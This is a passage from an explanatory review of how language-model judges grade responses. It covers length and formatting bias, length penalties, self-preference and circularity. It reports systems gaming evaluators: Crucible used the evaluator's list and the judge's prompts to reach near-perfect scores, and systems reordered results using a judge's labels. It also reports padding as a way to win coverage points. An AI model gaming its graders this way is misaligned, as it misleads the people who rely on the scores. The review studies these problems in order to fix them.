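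*ResearchRubrics* covers the other extreme, with reports of 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments). The correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's research systems, and lower for Perplexity's, which wrote the shortest reports. At 0.28, length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. Each correlation is calculated across one system's reports on different questions, so it also depends on which questions call for long reports. The paper suggests that longer reports mostly score higher because they contain more information, but acknowledges that judges could also favor length when they mark individual criteria. To test this, researchers would have to vary a response's length without changing its information.

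### Padding without new content

Soumik ran that kind of experiment with pairwise comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The model also wrote 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie.

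Soumik subtracts the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter or plain version from the share in which it preferred the longer or formatted one. A score of 1 means that the judge always chose the longer or formatted version, and 0 means no overall preference. The last column comes from a smaller test, in which two people chose between the formatted and plain versions of 30 pairs:

| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for formatted | Chose formatted, 30 pairs |
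|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Three of the judges clearly favored the longer version. Claude Sonnet 4's score of -0.12 means it chose the shorter version in only six more pairs than the longer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

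The length pairs have two flaws. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so in about a third of the test, choosing the longer text meant choosing the original. The expanded version also always came first, so the longer text was first in 34 pairs and second in 16. A judge that always picked the first response would have a length preference of +0.36.

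But position probably explains little of the result. Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Soumik used a combined remedy that included showing each pair in both orders, all five judges favored the longer version, by 0.14 to 0.56.

A second set of 25 pairs tested whether the judges could recognize useful length. Soumik cut comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge that always chose the longer text would also pass this test, so the result mainly shows that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which had no clear preference for padded answers, don't simply prefer short ones.

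### Why another study found almost no verbosity bias

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including all five that Soumik tested. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for longer text in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001.

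The two studies measure different things. In Soumik's pairs, length was supposed to be the only reason to prefer one response over the other. The responses in an ordinary pair also differ in accuracy, relevance and completeness, and these differences can outweigh a preference for length. A judge that uses length mainly as a tiebreaker would therefore look biased in Soumik's test and nearly unbiased in Norman and colleagues'.

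A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a judge ignores length. If the longer responses in a benchmark were slightly worse on average, an unbiased judge would tend to choose the shorter ones, and a judge biased toward longer responses might show no correlation. Norman and colleagues' result suggests that verbosity bias rarely decides comparisons on MT-Bench, but a system might still gain from padding its answers.

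### Headings, bullets and bold text

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred formatted text. Soumik showed each pair in this comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so position can't explain the preference.

A preference for formatted text would be partly reasonable if readers find it easier to use. The two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, equivalent to a preference of about +0.13. Their sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 70%, and one of them was Soumik. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Even so, three of the judges chose formatted text well over 70% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human average.

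The preference depended heavily on the subject. For math questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version every time. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o favored plain prose by 0.45. Headings and lists are more useful in a worked solution than in a story, so the judges' preferences may be partly justified. But an effect this large is a problem for any benchmark of technical questions, because a system could win close comparisons just by adding headings.

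### What the remedies changed

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including the plain prompt. Two of them, step-by-step reasoning and a combination of several remedies, have detailed results for length. The combined remedy uses step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, shows each pair in both orders, and calls a tie if the verdicts disagree. The preference for longer text changed as follows:

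| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the preference for length in any judge, and GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly favoring longer text. A judge that lists each response's merits may find more to list in the longer one. The combined remedy's criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, which could also favor longer responses.

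Formatting bias responded better to the remedies. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but both models remained strongly biased. The combined remedy was less consistent: it lowered Llama's bias to 0.35 but raised Claude's to 0.73. Swapping the order alone changed formatting bias by at most 0.06.

The effect on accuracy was different again. The next table shows how much each remedy changed agreement with the benchmark's labels, in percentage points, from the worst result among the five judges to the best:

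| Remedy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on five criteria | 1 | -1.0 to +2.2 | -8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Both orders, tie if they disagree | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | -11.1 to -1.5 |
| Combined remedy | 2 | -0.5 to +11.5 | -13.0 to +4.0 |

Soumik also tested voting among repeated calls, voting among models from different companies, giving the judge a reference answer, and a larger combination, but recommends none of these. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined remedy had the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same remedy, at about 15 times the price.

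Step-by-step reasoning is the safest general choice in this table, since it didn't lower agreement with people for any judge on either benchmark. But a remedy can raise agreement and also strengthen a bias. The combined remedy raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on MT-Bench by 7.5 points, while the model's preference for longer text grew from 0.24 to 0.36. So an evaluator who wants to reduce a particular bias has to measure it directly.

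### From pairs to single responses

These results all come from pairwise comparisons, where length and formatting can break a tie. Both may matter less when a judge marks one response against a list, since whether the response mentions a required point such as stomach bleeding has little to do with its layout.

Even direct scoring can give a very different picture. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, had language models predict how 14 historical figures behaved in episodes from their autobiographies. Judges scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the actual passage. To test the judges, Gulaya gave them the passage itself as the response, and then the same passage with generic padding. Both should score 5. Three of the seven judges also appear in Soumik's study:

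| Judge | Preference for longer text in pairs | Score for the exact passage | Score with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 4.15 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 5.00 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | 5.00 | 3.35 |

The two Gemini models favored longer text in pairwise comparisons but took points off for padding when they scored a single response. Three Claude models gave the padded passage full marks, and GPT-5.4 gave it 4.80. The test could hardly detect a bonus for padding, because most judges had already given the exact passage the maximum score. The two studies also padded text differently. Even so, a bias measured in pairwise comparisons may differ in size, or even direction, in another kind of grading.

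Neither study tested whether length or formatting affects marks against a reference list, but an evaluator can test this on a small sample. For each response, a model writes one version padded with no new facts and another without headings or bullets, and a person checks that the content hasn't changed. The judge then marks the original and both new versions. Suppose 50 responses have 20 points each, for 1,000 marks. If padding adds credit on 50 marks and removes it on 10, the net gain is 40 marks, or 4 percentage points. Marking the originals a second time shows how many marks change even when the response doesn't.

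Soumik recommends giving all responses the same formatting before judging them. This is easy for headings and bold text, but tables need care. If a program removes the structure of a table of drug doses, the judge may be unable to match each dose to its drug.

### Wordy non-answers

Padding can also raise the score of a response that doesn't answer the question. Gulaya found that when a model had no information about the person, wordy non-answers scored higher than short refusals. The wordy ones hedged, recited loosely related facts, or asked which of two things the question meant. The correlation between length and score was 0.60 in this condition and close to zero when the model had received facts about the person.

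The 0.60 figure probably overstates how much the judges favored length. Short responses were often refusals, which deserve the lowest scores, while longer ones were more likely to attempt a prediction and so could deserve higher scores. Many responses were also much longer than 1,500 characters, but the judges saw only the first 1,500, so the rest couldn't have raised their scores.

The scores for refusals alone are more direct evidence. The scale assigned refusals a 1, but of 192 refusals, 9.4% had an average score of at least 2 and 3.1% had at least 3. One that included related facts scored 2.80. But in a separate check, refusals that repeated phrases from the supplied facts scored no higher than other refusals in the same condition, so repeating facts may not explain the higher scores. Gulaya also makes the software that the study tests, and treats the inflated scores as a sign that the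 software's true benefit is larger than measured.

A reference list of claims should make this mistake less likely, because a non-answer contains none of them. If the list only names topics, a non-answer can still earn credit by mentioning them.

### Why coverage rewards padding even when the judge is unbiased

Even an unbiased judge would leave an incentive to write more, because an extra sentence may earn a point and can't lose one unless the list also penalizes faults.

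Suppose a response covers 10 of 20 equally weighted points and scores 50%. If the system that wrote it adds ten generic sentences about the subject, each with a 10% chance of making another listed point, they add one point on average and raise the score to 55%. The other nine sentences are useless to the reader but don't lower the score. The incentive to pad is stronger when the grader gives credit for points the response doesn't make.

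If developers choose between two versions of a system by coverage score, they will tend to keep the wordier one, even if neither was designed to raise its score through length. Training on the score also favors longer responses. It nearly tripled the length of responses from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model.

### Charging for length

One solution is to subtract something for each extra character. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians, adjusts its scores this way:

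> adjusted score = s − c × (L − 2,000)

Here s is the score from the written criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, L is the length of the final answer in characters, and c is the penalty per character. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score. HealthBench Professional sets c at 0.0000294, so a 4,400-character answer loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or 7.1 points out of 100. If it originally scored 60, its adjusted score is 52.9, which ranks it below a 2,000-character answer that scored 55.

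This adjusted score is now in regular use. For example, *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of five medical benchmarks, uses it to compare 22 models. The index adjusts each of a model's 4,200 grades, averages them, and then limits the result to the range from 0 to 100. If it instead raised each negative grade to zero before averaging, a very poor answer could grow longer with no further penalty.

The penalty per character reflects a judgment about how much a reader's time is worth. HealthBench Professional deducts one point out of 100 for every 340 extra characters. HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases from the original HealthBench, has a higher penalty of 0.0000784 per character, which deducts one point for every 128 extra characters. At that rate, the 4,400-character answer would lose 18.8 points.

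The size of the length penalty also determines whether padding raises the score. If the ten generic sentences from the earlier example have 100 characters each and are added to a response of 2,000 characters, the penalty for them is 2.9 points at the lower rate and 7.8 at the higher one. They add 5 points on average, so padding raises the score only at the lower rate. On this list, a sentence raises the expected score if its chance of earning credit for a required point is above about 6% at the lower rate or about 16% at the higher one.

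### What a length penalty gets wrong

The formula deducts as much for a sentence that tells a patient when to call an ambulance as for one saying that health is important. If the list includes the ambulance advice, the credit will easily exceed the deduction, but if the list omits it, the system loses points for including it. A length penalty therefore makes gaps in the list more harmful.

The 2,000-character baseline is also the same for every question, so it is generous for a question about the maximum dose of one drug and tight for a request to compare four treatments. It doesn't suit all languages either, since 2,000 characters of Chinese hold far more information than 2,000 characters of English.

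Answers shorter than the baseline receive a bonus. An empty response with no fault penalties would score 5.9 points at the lower length-penalty rate and 15.7 at the higher one, which removes the advantage of a scale on which empty responses score zero. An evaluator could fix this by penalizing length above the baseline without rewarding length below it.

A length penalty subtracts the same amount whether or not the judge favored the longer response, so it doesn't correct the judge's bias. If a response gained undeserved points through padding, the penalty may cancel some of them, but it takes just as many from an equally long response that deserved all of its points.

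### Other ways to discourage padding

The simplest alternative is to state a length limit in the question. All systems then have the same limit and must select what to include, which is part of writing a good answer. A system can still pad up to the limit, so the limit should be close to the length a good answer needs. Cutting off long responses without warning is less fair, because it may remove the main point of a response that builds up to it.

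Another option is to add faults such as verbosity or irrelevance to the list, as *ResearchRubrics* does. Unlike a penalty per character, this doesn't lower the score of a long response that stays on the subject. But the judge has to decide what counts as irrelevant, which is harder than finding a fact, and each fault can be penalized only once per response. Suppose the positive weights add up to 60 and an irrelevant tangent has a weight of -1. The first tangent lowers the score by 1.7 points out of 100, and the next nine don't lower it any further. A heavier weight for long irrelevant passages would better discourage responses with many tangents.

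Evaluators can also compare systems at the same length. Suppose System A covers 60% of the points in 4,000 characters and System B covers 50% in 2,000. The evaluator then asks both for answers of about 2,000 characters. If A's coverage falls to 48%, its lead came from writing more. If it falls only to 58%, the lead came from broader knowledge or better selection of material. This is the clearest of these tests, but it requires new responses.

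A statistical correction avoids that problem. Soumik notes that AlpacaEval, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, has a version of its win rates that adjusts for length afterward. But adjusting coverage scores for length can take away credit that answers deserve. In the example of the terse and wordy writers, the more complete answers were longer because they made more points.

For most evaluations, a stated length limit is probably the best place to start, because it discourages padding without changing what the score means. If a limit would be unrealistic, publishing the average length next to the unadjusted coverage score at least lets readers see how much added length came with the extra coverage. In the example above, System A covered 10 percentage points more with responses that were twice as long.

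## When the judge grades its own or related outputs

When GPT-5 grades its own answer, it may give more credit than the answer deserves. This bias, called self-preference, can extend to models from the same family, such as Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. It matters most when one judge grades every system in a comparison that includes its own model or a related one.

### Bias, leniency and quality

A judge may score its own answers highly because it is biased toward them, because it is lenient with everyone, or because its answers are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the sources hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a given competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also put its answers in about second place on average.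 Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, yet it placed its answers 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did.

Pombal and colleagues measure self-preference using only the points that a response fails to make:

> self-preference ratio = false credit rate on the judge's own responses / average false credit rate on unrelated models' responses

Suppose a judge wrongly credits 12% of the points missing from its own responses and 8% of the points missing from unrelated models' responses. The ratio of these rates, 1.5, measures favoritism toward its own responses. A lenient judge that credits 30% of the missing points in both cases has a ratio of 1. A better model misses fewer points, but that alone doesn't change the rate at which the judge wrongly credits them. A separate ratio measures favoritism toward models related to the judge.

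### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues used 12 models from five families as both writers and judges on three benchmarks. A program can check the criteria in two of them, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the judge had to predict whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. No program can check the physician-written criteria in the third benchmark, HealthBench, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference, taking the largest openly available or affordable model from each family.

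In this table, bold marks ratios that are clearly above 1:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | **1.54** | **1.16** |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | **1.03** |
| Gemma 3 27B | **1.08** | 1.03 | **1.10** |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | **1.17** | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | **1.34** | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | **2.21** | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | **1.06** |
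| Qwen3 235B | **1.30** | 0.83 | **1.12** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | **5.97** | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | **20.15** | **1.54** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | **1.71** | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | **1.78** | 0.93 |

Objective criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference, but self-preference is far from universal. On HealthBench, four judges had ratios clearly below 1, meaning they were stricter with their own failures than with other models'.

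GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 on code and still be 97% accurate because its own failures were a tiny part of what it judged. Its code failed only 337 tests. As a judge, it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Those 128 errors are about 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 marks it gave. They would raise its own pass rate by about two points, from 94.1% to 96.3%, if it made no errors in the other direction.

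A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the 12 judges' average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was about 14, 15 and 7 in three groups and zero in the easiest. When they compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Difficulty seems to explain only part of GPT-5's ratio of 20.

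The remaining effect could come from repeated mistakes instead of favoritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread it the same way when it judges the program. Comparing tests that both models failed doesn't rule this out, because the models may have failed for different reasons. Repeated mistakes should matter less with a list of claims, since the judge doesn't have to work out the answer. The smaller ratios on IFEval fit this explanation.

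### How far it moves a score

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each judge's scores were from the reference after subtracting the judge's average leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own outputs by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

Self-preference explains only part of this overrating. Four unrelated judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, and the two Claude judges overrated GPT-5 by 1 to 2. Five of the 12 judges underrated themselves. GPT-5 led the benchmark by 8 points, so its bonus wouldn't have changed its rank. But the next three models scored 63.0, 60.5 and 58.6, and a bonus of 4.6 points would have moved the lowest of them above the other two.

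The reference may hide some of the bias because it includes a vote from the judge's own model family. Removing that vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, but hardly changed the other ratios.

Being a response's author raised the judge's odds of a favorable error by 8% more for criteria that penalize faults than for other criteria. The increase was much larger for some topics, with the odds multiplied by about 2.2 for emergency referrals and 6.5 for communication, though the communication figure is very uncertain (95% interval 1.1 to 38). Criteria that grade the quality of a response's communication, which HealthBench labels separately from its topics, showed no such effect.

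Point-by-point marking still produced significantly less self-preference on IFEval than pairwise comparison. Asking the judge for the total number of criteria met produced about as much self-preference as marking each criterion. Marking one criterion per call produced slightly more than marking the whole list at once. These comparisons left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost.

### Why an exam study found no bias

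Lin found no preference for the judge's own family in the exam study, where judges graded against detailed rubrics:

| Judge | Average for GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Average for Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Both judges gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher scores, but the gap was smaller when Sonnet was the judge. If the judges favored their own answers, the gap should have been larger with Sonnet as the judge.

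The study could easily have missed a modest bias, because the answers lost only about 13% of the marks. A response that misses 13% of the required points gains 1.6 percentage points from its own model at a false credit rate of 12%, and 1.0 from another model at a rate of 8%. Twenty-four questions are too few to detect a difference of half a percentage point. Lin also cautions that, with one model per family, the design can't separate self-preference from other differences between the two models.

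Pombal and colleagues' design is better for detecting the bias because it isolates the failures and the correct marks are known for two of its benchmarks. Lin's design is closer to grading against a list of facts because most of its rubrics state the official answer. The results are compatible if stating the answer leaves the judge less room for bias, but nobody has tested this with the same models and responses.

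A reference answer doesn't always remove self-preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. All 12 favored their own captions, even when they were shown human-written ones for reference. The study measured how unusual each model's score for its own captions was among the 12 judges, not how many points the bias added. A set of human captions also leaves more room for opinion than a list of required facts.

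### Larger effects in direct comparisons

The largest self-preference figure, 73.3 percentage points, comes from the dictionary study by Piaget and colleagues, in which four models compared definitions from dictionaries and from one another. A win rate can't show how much of such a gap is bias, because a model that writes better definitions should also choose its own more often.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much quality can distort the measurement. Judges from four families compared responses from the same families, but never judged their own outputs. The table shows how often each family's responses won, with ties counted as half a win:

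| Responses from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Yi judge's bias is visible only when its verdicts are compared with those of the other judges. It chose Yi's responses about half the time, while the others chose them only 42.1% of the time. Each family's responses were chosen 3 to 8 percentage points more often when the judge was from the same family. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect.

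Ansari and colleagues similarly compare each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of that answer. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the others did, out of a possible seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge has less room to raise its own answer when the others already rank it highly. They put Claude Opus 5 near second place, so it could gain only about one position, and it gained 0.97. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagrees with the others could still be right.

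The judges in that study also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Without these criteria, the average bias was 1.26 positions, almost the same as with them. Ansari and colleagues conclude that better rubrics are not an effective remedy. But their criteria were broad, and the judges didn't have to rank answers by their scores, so the result is weak evidence about lists of specific claims.

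Another approach is to pair a judge's own response with an equally good one from another model and see which the judge picks. An unbiased judge should pick each about half the time. A program can build these pairs from other judges' scores, without human marks, but "equally good" then means only that those judges scored the two responses the same, and they may share a bias.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

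*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label alone can change a score. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognize its own wording. The same ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale.

Calling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made it. Compared with no label, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another language model" label. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, although it slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

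Revealing the real model names had a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues did this, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. A model may not recognize its own name, and a name also carries a reputation. Either kind of label can influence the score, so the evaluator should remove both, including any sentence in which a response identifies its author.

Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after they adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. With those judges included, the bias was 0.18 points. They take this as support for the view that much of the reported self-preference is measurement error. The experiment can't show that for written responses, though, because it removed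 the wording that might cause the bias.

### Familiar wording and self-recognition

A judge may prefer text that resembles what it would write itself. Language models assign a probability to each token, so researchers can use these probabilities to measure how familiar a response is to a judge. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges typically assigned a probability of about 50% to tokens in responses from their own model family and 25% to tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make a response both more predictable and more highly rated.

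Familiarity explains less of the self-preference in point-by-point marking. Pombal and colleagues took the nine judges whose probabilities they could read and compared only the responses most predictable to each one. The self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on code. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where there was little bias even without this restriction.

The judge may instead recognize its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether they had written each response. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognized its own program and 0.72 when it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). These results suggest that recognition affects scores, but the cause could run the other way, because a judge that believes a program is correct may be more willing to claim it. The label experiment shows that a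 judge's belief that it wrote a response can change the score, but not that judges form this belief on their own while grading.

Difficulty also contributes. On code, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

### One model writes the list, the response and the marks

In the triangle trade example, GPT-4o wrote the answer and the list, then marked the answer. The answer scored much higher on vital points than it did with a human-edited list and a human assessor. One answer can't show how much of this gap comes from using the same model throughout, but it illustrates a risk beyond self-preference. If the same model writes the list and the response, both will tend to include and omit the same things, so the score can be too high even when the marks are correct.

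*Insider Knowledge* tested an extreme version with a system called Crucible, which writes its own questions about a topic, finds passages that answer them, and builds a report from the results. When the researchers gave Crucible the evaluators' handwritten list instead, its coverage rose by 44% to 59%. When it also used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would earn no credit, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

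The credit was correct because the sentences did cover the listed points, but the list was no longer an independent test of what the system would include. When the researchers themselves compared two reports on the same topic, one from the ordinary system and one from the version with inside knowledge, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts.

A system can benefit without seeing the evaluator's list if it guesses questions on it. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible guessed one of the handwritten questions, about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay one plaintiff. Such matches are probably more common when a model also writes the evaluator's list. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which generates lists of questions and answers, found that lists written by Llama worked less well than lists written by Claude at a TREC evaluation where ten of the systems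 used Crucible with a Llama model. *DoGMaTiQ* attributes this mainly to circularity, though Llama may also write worse lists.

Circularity can also invalidate an earlier check against people. *Insider Knowledge* describes a test of the automatic relevance labeler UMBRELA. UMBRELA's system rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with human rankings, but this fell to 0.63 after the systems used UMBRELA's labels to reorder their documents. Among the top ten systems, it was 0.38. An evaluator therefore needs to repeat the human check when the systems start to include parts of the judge.

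Having people choose the points, as Dietz proposes, also protects against circularity. Letting a model propose them weakens this protection, even with human review, because reviewers tend to approve what the model suggests (the rubber-stamp effect). If people can't write the list, the next best option is to use different model families to write the list, produce the responses and judge them.

### A judge from another family

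The simplest remedy for self-preference is a judge unrelated to any of the systems it grades. Using another model from the same company isn't enough. When grading code, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failures at nine times the rate it passed those of unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own failures. Models from different companies can also be related, because developers train models on one another's outputs or on similar data. In Koyama and colleagues' study, the judge InternVL2.5-8B favored captions from two models made by other developers.

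An outside judge may also be impossible to find when a comparison includes every major model family. Giving each system a judge from another family would avoid self-preference, but a system could then win because its judge was more lenient.

### A panel

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. Suppose five judges decide each point by majority vote, and each wrongly credits 8% of missing points, but one of them wrongly credits 12% in responses it wrote. If their errors are independent, the panel wrongly credits about 0.6% of the missing points in that judge's responses and 0.5% in responses from a model that isn't on the panel, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to about 0.1.

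Real judges share errors, so the benefit is smaller. Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of the five families, including GPT-5, by majority vote. The ratio on code fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's responses and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the ratio for Gemma 3 27B's responses was only 0.41, so the panel was still more lenient toward some models' failures than others'. The panel made no statistically clear difference on IFEval. Even on criteria that every model had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they wrongly credited some of the same ones.

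Results also depend on which models are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across four model families with one in which a judge was related to only one of the two candidates. Some of those changes may come from the judges' strong position bias. A balanced panel also does not help a system whose family has no judge on the panel.

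In Lin's study, where there was no visible self-preference, larger panels added almost nothing to average reliability, which was 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six, though the least reliable pair reached only 0.869. Reliability here measures agreement among the judges, so it doesn't rule out a bias they all share. Still, two or three judges from different model families are probably enough for grading against a list of clear factual claims.

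### Disputed points

An evaluator can also drop the points on which judges often disagree. This reduced self-preference on IFEval, presumably because a judge can more easily favor its own responses when a criterion is unclear. But this method keeps the points on which all the judges make the same mistake, and it may remove points that are difficult but important. If judges disagree about whether a response warns of a dangerous drug interaction, it is better to rewrite the point or ask a person to mark it than to delete it.

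More reasoning is not a reliable alternative. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, both with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate at high effort than at its default setting, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63.

People can check whether a remedy has worked by marking missing points in responses from the judge's own family and from unrelated models. A few dozen points of each kind would probably reveal a difference as large as GPT-5's on code, 38% against 2%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12% against 8% would require nearly 900 points of each kind, and more if errors cluster within responses. For a small evaluation, choosing an unrelated judge therefore takes much less work than proving that a related one is fair.
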